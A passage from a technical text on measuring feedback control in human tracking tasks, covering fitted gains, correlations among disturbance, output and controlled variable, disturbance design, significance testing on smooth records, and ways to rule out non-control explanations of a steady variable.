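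None of these figures is a fixed property of the person. Elkind's fitted gain fell from about 53 for his slowest input to 0.7 for the fastest that his subjects would track in this way. Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, warns that a fitted gain can change greatly while the person's strategy stays the same. His simplest example is a relay that pushes with full force in a direction set only by the sign of the error. Its output never changes size, so its apparent gain halves if the errors double, which could easily be mistaken for adaptation.

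### Fitting a simulated controller

A fourth route is to build a controller in software, give it the same disturbance as the person, and adjust it until its hand moves as the person's did. The controller in *DEMO2* has three adjustable numbers: a reference value, a gain and a slowing factor. On each cycle it works out

new output = old output + (gain × error − old output) / slowing

where the error is the reference value minus the cursor position. With a slowing factor of 1 the output would jump straight to gain × error. Larger values make it cover only part of the distance on each cycle.

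After a one-minute run, the program has recorded 1,800 positions of the person's handle. The user changes the three numbers and reruns the model, trying to reduce the root-mean-square difference between the model's handle positions and the real ones. The model calculates its own cursor position from its own handle position and the recorded disturbance, so the person's noise never enters its input and the fit avoids the problem that affects the simple regression.

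Above a gain of about 10, however, the fit depends mainly on the ratio of the gain to the slowing factor. Powers found that a gain of 200 with a slowing factor of 1,500 fits as well as 1,000 with 7,500. A fitted gain of "at least 30" is therefore a lower bound, and the data may not show how far above it the real value lies. The manual also describes the gain as a measure of how important an error is to the controlling system, which is a strong interpretation of a number that the data constrain so loosely.

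The ratio hardly changes when the same person tracks a new disturbance of equal difficulty, and a model fitted to one run predicts the handle movements in the next almost as well as it matched those in the first. The ratio changes with the difficulty of the task, however. Powers suggested that people respond less than proportionally to large errors. Adding a lag to the model's perception usually cuts the remaining mismatch by 5 to 10% in a practised subject, so the basic model leaves out a real effect.

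Lag alone can also reproduce the disagreement between the estimators. A controller with a ratio of 200/1,500 at 30 cycles a second, whose output accumulates without leaking, moves the hand at 4 units per second for every unit of error. With no noise and a disturbance that has a standard deviation of 100 spread evenly over frequencies up to 0.2 Hz, the variance ratio gives a gain of 4.7 and the slope on the disturbance gives 31. The regression of output on cursor gives 0, because the cursor sets the hand's speed, and over a long record a fluctuating quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. The true steady-state gain is infinite, since the hand keeps moving until the error is gone. Even the estimate of 31 is therefore an average over the frequencies in the disturbance, and a slower disturbance would have given a higher figure.

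### Loops that move in steps

Powers worked out in 1978 why the slowing factor is needed. Many accounts of behaviour treat feedback as a sequence in which the organism responds, sees the result and responds again. If a loop with a gain of 30 and a constant disturbance of 10 worked this way, the cursor would start at 10, the hand would move to −300 and the cursor would go to −290. The hand would then move to 8,700 and the cursor to 8,710. Each round multiplies the hand's distance from its equilibrium by −30. Any loop computed this way fails to settle if its gain is 1 or more, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that feedback in behaviour must be weak.

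The remedy is to let the output move only a fraction K of the way towards its target on each step:

new o = old o + K (−G c − old o)

Replacing c with old o + d turns this into

new o = (1 − K(1 + G)) × old o − K G d

The bracket multiplies whatever distance remains from equilibrium. It is zero when K = 1/(1 + G), and the loop then settles in a single step. It reaches −1 when K = 2/(1 + G), and the loop then swings back and forth for ever. Beyond that the swings grow. For a gain of 30 the best fraction is 1/31, or 0.032, and the limit is 2/31, or 0.065. With a disturbance of 10, the cursor's next three positions are:

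| Fraction moved per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 | settles slowly |
| 1/31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | settles at once |
| 0.05 | −5.0 | 3.3 | −1.3 | swings, then settles |
| 2/31 | −9.4 | 10 | −9.4 | swings for ever |
| 0.07 | −11 | 14 | −15 | runs away |
| 1 | −290 | 8,710 | −261,290 | runs away |

The loops that settle all do so at 10/31, or about 0.32, which matches the steady-state formula. The slowing factor in the 1990 program is 1/K, so the best slowing factor is 1 + G. At exactly half that value the model oscillates forever, and below half it diverges.

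Powers regarded these oscillations as artefacts of the calculation when the model represents a person, whose eye and hand work continuously. They can be removed by shortening the time steps until the fitted slowing factor is well above 1 + G. The limit is real for a program that observes and acts once per step, because it can't shorten its steps. At the best fraction, a controller with a gain of 30 moves its output by only 30/31 of a unit for each unit of deviation. It also keeps 30/31 of its previous output, so the corrections accumulate to produce the high gain.

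## Correlations between disturbance, output and controlled variable

Correlations are easier to obtain than gains. They don't depend on units, so an investigator can calculate them before working out how far a given hand movement shifts the cursor. A tracking record gives three correlations, one for each pair among the disturbance, the output and the controlled variable. Under good control, the output almost exactly mirrors the disturbance, even though the person senses only the controlled variable, which has almost no correlation with either.

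Powers found that, ignoring signs, the correlation between handle and disturbance was normally above 0.99, and he could often reach 0.998 himself in the simpler tasks. The controlled cursor's correlation with the handle or with its own disturbance was normally below 0.1, and well-practised subjects often got it down to zero, to two significant figures.

The covariances already worked out for the invented run give a similar result:

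| Pair | Covariance | Product of standard deviations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle and disturbance | −9,702 | 98 × 100 = 9,800 | −0.99 |
| Cursor and handle | −98 | 14.1 × 98 = 1,386 | −0.07 |
| Cursor and disturbance | 298 | 14.1 × 100 = 1,414 | 0.21 |

The 0.21 is higher than Powers' figure because the handle in this run moves 2% less than the disturbance. With equal spreads, the cursor's correlations with the handle and with the disturbance would both be √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between handle and disturbance. This gives 0.07 for r = −0.99 and 0.03 for r = −0.998, so Powers' figures are consistent with each other. The exact sizes of the weak correlations mean little, since a 2% change in the handle's spread can triple one of them.

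### Why the controlled variable drops out

The strong correlation between disturbance and handle arises because the cursor's position is the sum of the two. If the cursor stays still, every movement of the disturbance requires an equal and opposite movement of the handle, however the person achieves this.

The correlations are weak because little of the cursor's remaining movement is uncancelled disturbance. In the invented run, the cursor's movement has a standard deviation of 14 units, and the uncancelled disturbance alone accounts for a standard deviation of only 3. A loop gain of 33 turns those 3 units into about 97 units of hand movement. The cursor's record therefore contains the cause of the hand's movement, but mixed with other movement more than four times as large.

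Noise isn't the only reason. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller with no noise at all. Its output changes at a rate proportional to the error:

rate of change of output = k × (reference − controlled variable)

controlled variable = output + disturbance

With k at 100 per second, the controller settles in about 0.01 seconds, while the disturbance drifts over about one second. In a run of 1,000 seconds with a fixed reference, the correlation was −0.999 between output and disturbance, 0.002 between output and controlled variable, and 0.043 between controlled variable and disturbance. The disturbance's standard deviation was 23.2 times that of the error, which Kennaway calls the disturbance rejection ratio. Measured against the variation expected if the controller did nothing, this is a stability factor of −22.

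The correlation is only 0.002 because the variable in this controller, as in the lagging hand model, is proportional to the output's rate of change, which makes the two uncorrelated over a long run. For any quantity x, the product of x and its rate of change is half the rate of change of x², so over a whole run these products add up to half the difference between the final and initial values of x². That sum stays small however long the run lasts, while the total variation keeps growing.

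Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero in runs like these, which would include the 0.043. But 0.043 is also the value expected if the variable has no correlation with the output. Its correlation with the disturbance then equals the ratio of its standard deviation to the disturbance's, which is 1/23.2 here.

Marken (2014), in *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, tests whether the hand responds to some feature of the cursor's movement that a correlation misses, using an online tracking task that repeats the same disturbance halfway through. If it does, identical hand movements should go with similar cursor movements. The hand movements in the two halves typically correlate at about 0.99, but the cursor movements typically correlate at close to 0, and rarely above 0.3. Players can check that they aren't repeating the movements from memory by closing their eyes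 for the second half. When they do, the cursor strays far from the target.

The invented run would show the same pattern. If the person's noise is different each time, each quantity's correlation between two runs with the same disturbance is the square of its correlation with that disturbance. The correlation between runs is therefore 0.98 for the hand and 0.04 for the cursor. Marken's explanation is that the cursor does cause the hand's movements, but the hand's simultaneous effect on the cursor hides this.

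### What the output–disturbance correlation leaves out

By the steady-state formula, a noise-free controller with a loop gain of only 3, whose output is proportional to the error, cancels three quarters of any disturbance. Its output is always −0.75 times the disturbance, so the correlation between them is −1.

| | Invented run | Noise-free controller, gain 3 | Kennaway's integrating controller |
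|---|---|---|---|
| Output with disturbance | −0.99 | −1 | −0.999 |
| Output with controlled variable | −0.07 | −1 | 0.002 |
| Controlled variable with disturbance | 0.21 | +1 | 0.043 |
| Slope of output on disturbance | −0.97 | −0.75 | −0.998 |
| S, do-nothing baseline | −6.1 | −3 | −22 |

The controller whose output correlates best with the disturbance has the worst control. The correlation measures how consistently the output follows the disturbance, so noise and delay weaken it. The slope of output against disturbance measures how much of the disturbance the output cancels.

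Delay alone could explain the invented run's correlation of −0.99. If the hand's movement matched the disturbance perfectly with the opposite sign, but 0.2 seconds late, the correlation would be −0.99 for a disturbance spread evenly over frequencies up to 0.2 Hz. Shifting the handle's record by a fraction of a second before calculating the correlation shows how much of the shortfall from −1 comes from delay.

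The weak correlations are also missing from the middle column. The controlled variable there is an exact quarter-size copy of the disturbance, so it correlates perfectly with both the disturbance and the output. Kennaway points out that a ball resting in a bowl shows the same pattern, since its position and the force pushing it back are both proportional to any steady push. Near-zero correlations are therefore typical of noisy or integrating controllers, and their absence doesn't rule out control.

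An investigator might replace the correlation with mutual information, a more general measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information would detect curved relations, but it ignores the sign. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) constructs two controllers that are identical except that one inverts its action. All the information measures in the framework are the same for both, yet without noise one always succeeds at its task and the other always fails. Similarly, in a tracking task where handle and disturbance have equal spreads, the cursor stays still if their correlation is −1, and the effect of the disturbance doubles if it is +1.

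### Good control with a weak correlation

Kennaway also simulated cases in which control stays good but the correlations change. In one, the reference varied as much as the disturbance and independently of it. The controlled variable followed the reference with a correlation of 0.998, but the correlation between output and disturbance weakened to −0.718. As in Marken's mind-reading experiment, the output both cancels the disturbance and makes the controlled variable follow the reference. Here each accounts for half of the output's variance, so the expected correlation is −1/√2, or about −0.71.

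An observer who didn't know the reference was moving might take this for mediocre control. The correlation between the controlled variable and the disturbance is more informative here. It was only −0.031, but would have been about 0.58 if the output had moved just as much but been unrelated to the disturbance.

In another simulation, the investigator could not measure an influence that contributed one tenth of the disturbance's variance. The output and the measured disturbance still had a correlation of −0.947. But adding the output to the measured disturbance gave a reconstruction of the controlled variable that had a correlation of only 0.132 with the actual variable. The controlled variable had a standard deviation of 0.046 and the missing influence one of 0.318, so the reconstruction consisted almost entirely of the missing influence. Better control makes the reconstruction worse, because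 the controlled variable then varies less relative to the missing influence.

The reconstruction also distorts the stability factor, giving about −2 on the do-nothing baseline when the true value is about −21. Recording the controlled variable directly is much safer. The program for home computers in Powers (1979), *The Nature of Robots Part 4*, stores only the handle and rebuilds the cursors afterwards, which works because the program generated the entire disturbance itself.

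The correlation between output and disturbance can also fall to near zero when the output sets how fast the variable changes. Kennaway simulated such a system with a moving reference and two disturbances, one that shifted the variable directly and one that acted on its speed. The variable followed the reference with a correlation of 0.997. The output's correlation was −0.527 with the disturbance to speed and −0.031 with the direct shift. To cancel a direct shift, the output has to match the shift's rate of change, which has no correlation with the shift. Summing the output over time before calculating the correlation fixes this, because the sum expresses the output as its effect on the variable.

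In all these simulations the disturbance was about a hundred times slower than the controller, and faster disturbances produce quite different patterns.

### The output curve reflects the environment

A correlation near −1 invites the investigator to plot output against disturbance and treat the curve as a description of the person. Powers' uneven handle, which had more effect near the edges of the screen, shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that a handle position h, as a fraction of its full range, moves the cursor by

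h/3 + 2h³/3

To cancel disturbances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the handle has to go to 0.26, 0.73 and 1.0 in the opposite direction. Any person or machine that kept the cursor still would produce the same curve, because it is the inverse of the rule linking handle to cursor. Someone who plotted only these points would conclude instead that the person reacts strongly to small disturbances and proportionally less to large ones. Control theorists call this mistake the behavioural illusion.

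The unevenness also weakens the correlation. If the disturbance is spread evenly over its range, perfect control would give a correlation of about −0.98 between the raw handle position and the disturbance. Converting the handle position to its effect on the cursor before calculating the correlation brings it back to −1.

In a more extreme version, Powers reversed the handle's effect near the centre of the screen, which made the feedback there positive. A few subjects complained that the handle was broken. They skipped across the central region as fast as they could and followed the expected inverse curve everywhere else.

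The same reasoning applies to an animal that must press a lever n times for each food pellet. If it controls the rate at which pellets arrive, doubling n should double its rate of pressing. Powers notes that animals do press faster as the requirement rises. This would follow from the schedule, though it may look like a law of motivation.

The curve contains some information about the person, but only in the small departures from perfect cancellation. In *Powers of Perceptual Control*, Taylor therefore recommends studying people in tasks they control fairly badly. When control is very good, many different internal mechanisms fit the data about equally well.

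### Searching data for causes

An investigator who doesn't know what a system controls may look for variables that correlate with its behaviour. In the tracking task, this would pick out the disturbance instead of the cursor. Powers imagined adding an indicator to the screen that showed the disturbance. The subject could ignore it and track as well as before. But a bystander would see that the indicator's large, smooth movements matched the hand's, while the cursor barely moved, and would conclude that the subject was responding to the indicator.

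Blocking the subject's view is a better way to identify the controlled variable. In the four-cursor task, when Powers covered the controlled cursor with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it. Covering any of the other cursors had no effect.

Many automated methods for finding causes in data assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causally connected variables will also be statistically related. A standard search begins by deleting the link between any two variables that appear independent. In Kennaway's first simulation, this would delete the controlled variable's links to both the disturbance and the output, and keep a link between those two, which have no direct causal connection. Neither a longer record nor small changes to the controller would help much.

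Control systems routinely cancel disturbances, which weakens the usual argument for faithfulness, that two causal routes are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance. Andersen (2012), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that violations are highly likely in evolved systems that maintain an equilibrium. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, studied systems in which a variable returns exactly to its old value after a lasting change, as it does under an integrating controller. They showed that search algorithms can then draw arrows that point the wrong way. They suggest this may explain why such algorithms, when applied to a popular set of protein measurements, disagree with the networks that biologists accept.

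Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that regulated systems violate the faithfulness assumption by design, but considers this harmless if the causal model fits the time scale. Turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat warms the room for a while without changing its long-run temperature, so a long-run model with no arrow from oven to temperature is correct. This is a good defence if the aim is to predict the temperature, but it is less help in discovering what the thermostat controls, because the missing arrow is evidence that temperature is the controlled variable.

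A controlled variable is often only approximately independent of the disturbance. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of steam engines, lets the speed depend slightly on the load. As with the controller with a gain of 3, even a small dependence can produce a strong correlation if there is little noise.

Experiments can rely on weaker assumptions than passive observation. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) shows that cancellation can hide a link from correlation tests even when the direct effect is large enough for an intervention to reveal. But Kennaway warns that intervening on a controlled variable is difficult, because the system will oppose a weak push, and a push strong enough to overwhelm it may produce untypical behaviour. For example, a candle next to a thermostat makes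 the furnace run less and the rest of the room colder. An investigator who noticed this might look for a candle detector that doesn't exist.

A near-zero correlation is not enough to identify a controlled variable, since most things that don't correlate with a system's behaviour are irrelevant to it. Real effects can also average out without any control. In an example from *When Dependence Disappears*, predators are associated with faster prey growth in one phase of a cycle and slower growth in another. A near-zero correlation is informative when there is a known physical route by which the disturbance should move the variable. In the invented run, the cursor's correlation with the disturbance is 0.21. It would be 1 if the hand stayed still, and 0.71 if the hand moved as much as it did but independently of the disturbance.

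## How large, how fast and how long to disturb

The measures described so far depend on both the system and the disturbance, which the investigator chooses in an experiment. If the disturbance is too small, too fast or too brief, a system with a good controller can appear to have none.

### Known effect, independent source

The investigator needs to know the disturbance's effect on the variable. If no computer program sets that effect, the investigator can measure it by switching the system off, applying the disturbance and recording how far the variable moves. In the invented run, overestimating the effect by 20% would change S on the do-nothing baseline from −6.1 to −7.5.

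The disturbance also has to be independent of what the system does. If a game gets harder whenever the player does well, its disturbances depend partly on the player's earlier movements, including the noise in them, and the covariance estimate of loop gain works only if noise and disturbance are unrelated. Significance testing also becomes harder. Harris and Miller (2023) point out that an analyst can't simply redraw the experimenter's random signal when the stimuli depend on the subject's previous actions. They describe a more elaborate method for such cases, but it is easier to generate the whole disturbance before the run starts.

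A single sine wave is independent of the subject but too easy to learn. Flach notes in *Control with an Eye for Perception* that an experienced operator may synchronize with one and briefly keep tracking with closed eyes. Elkind made most of his signals by adding together at least 40 sine waves, so they looked random but he knew exactly which frequencies they contained.

### Too small and too large

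Suppose the person in the invented run always has the same amount of noise, whatever the disturbance, and the handle can cancel at most 300 units. The loop gain stays at 33 throughout. If the disturbance has a standard deviation of 10, S on the do-nothing baseline is about +0.3, because the person's own noise moves the cursor more than the disturbance would. S is −2.6 at a standard deviation of 50 and about −6 at 100 and 150. It then weakens to −3.4 at 200 and −1.6 at 300, because the handle reaches the end of its travel more often and leaves the rest of the disturbance uncancelled.

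Real people have a wider range of good performance than this, because their noise shrinks when the task gets smaller. Elkind's subjects tracked signals with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.32 and 1 inch, seeing only the error. Their performance relative to signal size was much the same at all three, with a hint of extra noise at the smallest. They used their fingers for small movements and the wrist or forearm for large ones. Elkind guessed that the range might extend to 5 inches, where arm reach would become a limit. A sensor with a fixed error doesn't become more precise when the task gets smaller, so the smallest usable disturbance matters more for machines.

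### Too fast

Elkind also varied the speed of the signal. His three trained subjects tracked signals with a standard deviation of 1 inch and power spread evenly up to a cutoff frequency. He reported the remaining error as a share of the signal's variance, which converts directly into S on the do-nothing baseline:

| Cutoff frequency (Hz) | Remaining error, share of disturbance variance | Part of that error at frequencies above the cutoff | S, do-nothing baseline |
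|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.018 | 56% | −6.4 |
| 0.24 | 0.023 | 48% | −5.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.063 | 35% | −3.0 |
| 0.64 | 0.13 | 26% | −1.8 |
| 0.96 | 0.69 | 25% | −0.2 |
| 1.6 | 1.29 | 10% | +0.1 |
| 2.4 | 1.47 | 6% | +0.2 |

The same people therefore range from strong control to slightly worse than doing nothing. None of them was willing to track a 4 Hz signal in this way. The third column shows why the scores change. With slow signals, most of the error is movement that the signal didn't contain, so the subjects' own noise limits their control. With fast signals, most of the error is at the signal's frequencies, so the subjects are failing to cancel it.

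Delay causes this failure. If a disturbance completes a cycle every 0.4 seconds, someone who reacts 0.2 seconds late pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. Flach explains that a stable loop therefore needs a gain below 1 by the frequency at which the delay amounts to half a cycle. The frequency at which the gain falls to 1 is called the crossover frequency, and disturbances much faster than this pass through almost unopposed.

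Fast disturbances also change the correlations. In the simulations described earlier, Kennaway's controller settled about a hundred times faster than the disturbance changed. He then repeated them with a controller that took 1 second to settle and a disturbance with a coherence time of 0.1 seconds, meaning that its value at any moment was unrelated to its value 0.1 seconds earlier. The integrating controller's output still had no correlation with the controlled variable. In the versions with a moving reference or a partly unmeasured disturbance, the output did not correlate with any other variable.

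With an integrating controller, the controlled variable and the output are uncorrelated over a long run. The disturbance equals the variable minus the output, so the variances of the variable and the output add up to the disturbance's variance, and the squares of their correlations with the disturbance add up to 1. With the slow disturbance, the correlations were −0.999 for the output and 0.043 for the variable. With the fast one, the output can't build up before the disturbance changes, and its variance is at most a tenth of the disturbance's. Its correlation with the disturbance is then no stronger than −0.32, while the variable's is at least 0.95, and S lies between −0.05 and 0.

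An investigator who tried only the fast disturbance would see the variable move almost exactly as predicted for an uncontrolled variable, and would stop at the fifth step of Powers' test. Kennaway requires the disturbance to have "a magnitude and speed that the control system can handle".

### Sweeping size and speed

These limits are usually unknown in advance, so it is best to vary both size and speed, perhaps with three sizes and five speeds, and plot S against speed with one curve for each size. A curve that stays near 0 gives no evidence of control within the range tested. A typical curve for a controller is flat and strongly negative at slow speeds, then rises towards 0. The flat part shows how well the system controls when it has time to react. The speed at which S approaches 0 shows how quickly it can react, and a positive S beyond that speed suggests that late corrections are adding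 to the disturbance. If the flat part becomes more negative as the disturbance grows, fixed noise is limiting the score. If the flat part becomes less negative, the output is probably reaching its limit.

Two variables are easier to compare by their curves than by single scores. A beaver might control the noise of water better than the depth of its pond when disturbances are slow but worse when they are fast, and a single score for each variable would not show this.

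Several disturbances can share a run if each has its own frequencies. Flach describes a simulated hovering task in which Johnson and colleagues disturbed the aircraft's altitude, fore-and-aft position and sideways position with different sets of sine waves. Any altitude correction at a fore-and-aft frequency must have been a response to the fore-and-aft disturbance. Combining disturbances saves time, but it can't fully replace separate runs at different speeds, because people respond to the whole mixture. Elkind's results showed this: the fitted gain fell when the signals were faster.

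### What a smooth record is worth

The invented run has 3,600 values of each quantity, but a value recorded a sixtieth of a second after the last one is almost a copy of it. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. Medrano, Kheddar and Ramdani (2024), in *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance*, give it for the correlation between two long, smooth records as

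ν = T / ∫ ρ_x(τ) ρ_y(τ) dτ

where T is the length of the record and ρ(τ) is the correlation of a signal with itself τ seconds later. If both signals have their power spread evenly up to a frequency B, the integral is 1/(2B) and ν = 2BT. For 60 seconds at 0.2 Hz this gives 24. Their shortcut, which needs only the variance of each signal's rate of change, gives 24.6.

With 24 independent observations, two unrelated signals will have a correlation beyond ±0.40 about 5% of the time. An analyst who treated all 3,600 values as independent would set the threshold at ±0.033 and find "significant" correlations between most pairs of unrelated signals. In Kennaway's simulations of 1,000 pairs of unrelated smooth signals, each a million time steps long, the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.023, compared with 0.001 for a million independent values. Each million-step signal was therefore equivalent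 to about 1,900 independent observations, and sampling more often would not have increased that number.

The problem is common wherever signals drift. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten slowly drifting neurons and an unrelated behaviour. The usual test gave a significant relation between them in all 1,000 simulations.

The effective sample size also gives the range of S expected for an uncontrolled cursor. On Powers' baseline, S should fall between about −0.3 and +0.15 in 95% of one-minute runs, and between −0.07 and +0.06 in 95% of ten-minute runs. The values close to 0 that he reported fit the ten-minute range. The −1 he reported on short runs is far outside the one-minute range, which suggests that his disturbances contained fewer independent swings than their nominal bandwidth implies. It is therefore safer to calculate ν from the recorded signals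 than from the apparatus settings.

### Error bars for gain and S

As *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* points out, the same correction applies to regression slopes. In the invented run, the slope of handle on disturbance is −0.970, and the variance of the handle that the disturbance doesn't explain is 191. The standard error of the slope is

√(191 / (24 × 10,000)) = 0.028

The gain of 33 comes from an uncancelled share of 1 − 0.970 = 0.030, since G = 1/0.030 − 1. Adding or subtracting one standard error changes that share to 0.058 or 0.0016, so the gain could be anything from 16 to several hundred. Two standard errors give a lower limit of 11 and no upper limit, since the uncancelled share could be zero. About one run in seven would give a share below zero, and therefore a meaningless negative gain.

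The variance ratio is steadier because it doesn't require finding a 3-unit effect within 14 units of movement. A standard deviation estimated from 24 observations has an error of about 14%, so the ratio of two of them has an error of about 20%. The gain from the variance ratio is therefore 6.1, with a range of 4.6 to 7.5 at one standard error, and S on the do-nothing baseline has the same range with a minus sign. This gain still underestimates how strongly the system resists a push.

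These error bars assume that the person's noise is as slow as the disturbance. If the noise is spread evenly up to 1 Hz, only a fifth of it is at frequencies where it could be confused with the disturbance. The effective sample size for the slope is then 120, and the range for the gain narrows to 23 to 57. Elkind's third column suggests that much human noise is faster than a slow disturbance, so an effective sample size of 24 is cautious.

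With the cautious figure, it would take about 14 minutes of tracking to estimate the uncancelled share to within a quarter, and about 90 minutes to within a tenth. If the noise stays the same size, doubling the disturbance improves precision as much as recording for four times as long. A faster disturbance provides more independent observations per minute, but it may lower the gain that the investigator is trying to measure.

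### Why S is not a number of standard deviations

In 1978 Powers interpreted S as a number of standard deviations. He wrote that values of −4 to −9 put the chance that there is no control system between "one in thousands" and "one in billions". For a normal distribution, the chance is about one in 32,000 at four standard deviations, one in a billion at six and one in 10¹⁹ at nine, so his figures don't quite match even on his own interpretation.

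The larger problem is that S has no standard error in it. A score in standard deviations grows with the length of the record, because more data provide stronger evidence. S is a ratio of two spreads and stays about the same however long the run lasts. Two cases show the difference, using the standard test for a correlation with the effective sample size in place of the number of values:

| Case | S, independent-action baseline | Effective sample size | Distance from no relation | Approximate odds by chance |
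|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled tracker, 10 seconds | −9 | 4 | 2.6 standard deviations | 1 in 250 |
| Beginner, correlation −0.4, 1 minute | −0.29 | 24 | 1.9 standard deviations | 1 in 40 |
| Beginner, correlation −0.4, 10 minutes | −0.29 | 240 | 6.5 standard deviations | 1 in 30 billion |

Ten minutes of data from the beginner give far better evidence of some opposition to the disturbance than ten seconds from the expert, even though the beginner's control is far weaker. Odds this extreme depend on the exact shape of the distribution's tails, which nobody can check, so they are best reported as very small.

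### Tests that work on smooth records

Harris recommends a test that suits tracking experiments well, because it requires one of the signals to be randomly generated by the experimenter. For the cursor task it works like this:

1. Keep the recorded handle movements.
2. Run the disturbance program 999 more times to get 999 new patterns that the person never faced.
3. Add each new pattern to the handle record, and calculate S for the imaginary cursor that results.
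4. Compare the real S with these 999 values.

If S for the real disturbance is lower than S for every new disturbance, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. The test doesn't require an estimate of the effective sample size, because the new disturbances are exactly as smooth as the real one.

When the disturbance is natural, such as the weather, the investigator can match the outputs and disturbances from several runs in every possible way and compare S for the correct pairing with S for all the others. Harris advises at least five runs, and five give 120 possible pairings. The runs must have the same conditions but different disturbances, unlike those in Marken's demonstration, which repeats the same disturbance.

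Some popular alternatives are less reliable. In Harris's simulations, methods such as circularly shifting one record or scrambling the phases of its frequencies gave false positive rates of up to 100%. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* found that phase scrambling gave about 5% false positives on its own simulated data, the same as redrawing or re-pairing, so whether it fails depends on how the signals drift. Redrawing and re-pairing passed in both studies.

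Another option is to cut one record into blocks and shuffle them, which *Cross Mutual Information* (2025) does with blocks of five samples. In the cursor task, five samples last a twelfth of a second, so shuffling such short blocks would destroy the smoothness that the test is supposed to preserve. The blocks need to be much longer than the disturbance's swings, so at least 20 seconds in this task.

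Blocks are also useful for error bars. The investigator draws blocks at random with replacement, keeping the handle, disturbance and cursor together within each one, until the new record is as long as the original, and then recalculates S and the gain. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results is a reasonable range for S and for the gain. A one-minute run contains only three 20-second blocks, which is too few, so it is better to record ten or more runs and use each run as a block. For the gain, the investigator should add up the covariances across runs before dividing, because a single run with an uncancelled share near zero can give a gain in the thousands and distort the average.

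## Ruling out other explanations of a steady variable

A variable can be steady far beyond chance for reasons other than control, and a well-controlled variable can score close to 0. Most of the resulting mistakes about control leave signs in the record, and each has a remedy.

### Steady variables that nobody controls

Kennaway's example is a nail, which holds an object in place against many kinds of force without being a control system. A control system draws on a source of energy to keep its variable at the reference value. A nail, or a bowl holding a ball, has no such source and pushes back only while something displaces the object it holds.

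In cases like these, the expected variance is wrong. Suppose an investigator predicts that a series of pushes will tilt Powers' statue with a standard deviation of 10°, but the observed standard deviation is 0.5°. S is then −19. Once the investigator finds the iron rod behind the statue and includes its stiffness, the predicted standard deviation is also 0.5° and S is 0.

The pushes and tilts alone can't distinguish a spring from a feedback loop, because both obey the same formula. If an extra spring is G times as stiff as whatever held the object before, a steady push moves the object 1/(1 + G) as far as it did before. A leftover displacement doesn't rule out control, because a controller whose output is proportional to the error leaves one under a steady push, though an integrating controller doesn't. Cutting the power is more useful, since it stops the motors under a statue but makes no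 difference to a rod. Very fast pushes also help, because a spring resists them at once, while a controller needs time to react.

Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether a steady variable is controlled, as with adult body weight. People often gain about 10 kg over midlife while eating many tons of food. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* calculates that this is an energy error of about 0.2% and treats the accuracy as a sign of regulation. But a heavier body burns more energy, so extra food raises weight only until expenditure catches up. Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018), in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, call this a "settling point", which requires no feedback control. The competing explanation is a set point, a reference value that the brain defends. They find that observational studies of large human populations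 give no consistent evidence of biological control.

Experiments on animals are more informative. When researchers infuse liquid calories into animals' stomachs, the animals voluntarily eat less, and stop eating altogether if the infusion is large enough. After the infusions end, they keep eating little until their weight returns to baseline. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. A settling point would also bring the weight back down, but the animals would have a normal appetite. The change in eating is an output that opposes the disturbance, which is much better evidence of control than a steady weight. The sensing step of Powers' test is still unresolved, however, because the hormone that might carry the signal has not been identified.

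Surroundings can also limit how far a variable moves. Suppose the disturbance in the invented run acts on a cursor that stops at the edges of the screen, 50 units either side of the centre, and nobody is holding the stick. The cursor's standard deviation is about 43 instead of 100, so S is −1.3. The effect of the edges is visible in the record, where the cursor sits at exactly one edge or the other for 62% of the run. Including the edges in the prediction brings S back to 0. The experimenter can instead make the disturbance smaller, as Powers suggested for his home-computer version, where a cursor that left one side of the screen reappeared on the other.

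Sometimes a variable is steady because it moves with another one that a system controls. A thermostat in the hall, for example, may also keep the bedroom temperature steady. A disturbance that moves one variable and not the other can show which one the system controls. If someone opens the bedroom window, the bedroom cools and the furnace hardly responds.

Finally, a controller other than the one under test may be keeping the variable steady. In the statue story, Powers disconnects the strain gauges, the statue begins to tilt, and an angry groundskeeper appears to arrest the experimenter. When S is calculated against the do-nothing baseline, it is the same whichever controller keeps the variable steady. A second controller shows up as a slope of recorded output against disturbance that is too shallow to explain the variable's steadiness. If two controllers with gains of 30 and 3 share a variable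 and a reference value, their slopes are −0.88 and −0.09. Switching off each controller in turn confirms that both contribute. The uncancelled share of the disturbance rises from 2.9% to 3.2% without the weaker one, and to 25% without the stronger one.

### Control that goes unnoticed

A moving reference value is the most common reason why good control gets a poor score. In an experiment by Powers, subjects moved a cursor in a slow rhythm. Each subject first signalled, with the disturbance at zero, when the pattern on the screen was the one to keep, and Powers took that pattern as the reference. He judged the match by eye, which he considered adequate for a demonstration but not for serious work. He suggested measuring such a pattern by its amplitude, frequency and phase, each of which might or might not be controlled.

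Suppose the rhythm is a sine wave with an amplitude of 150 units, and the tracking is otherwise as good as in the invented run. The wave has a variance of 11,250, so the cursor's variance is 11,450 and S on the do-nothing baseline is +0.07. Subtracting the wave leaves a variance of 200 and an S of −6.1. The investigator has to estimate the wave from the undisturbed part of the run, because a flexible enough curve fitted to the disturbed record would leave a small remainder whether or not anyone was controlling the cursor. If there is no undisturbed part, the investigator can instead use the correlation between the variable and the disturbance, which stayed near zero in Kennaway's simulation with a moving reference.

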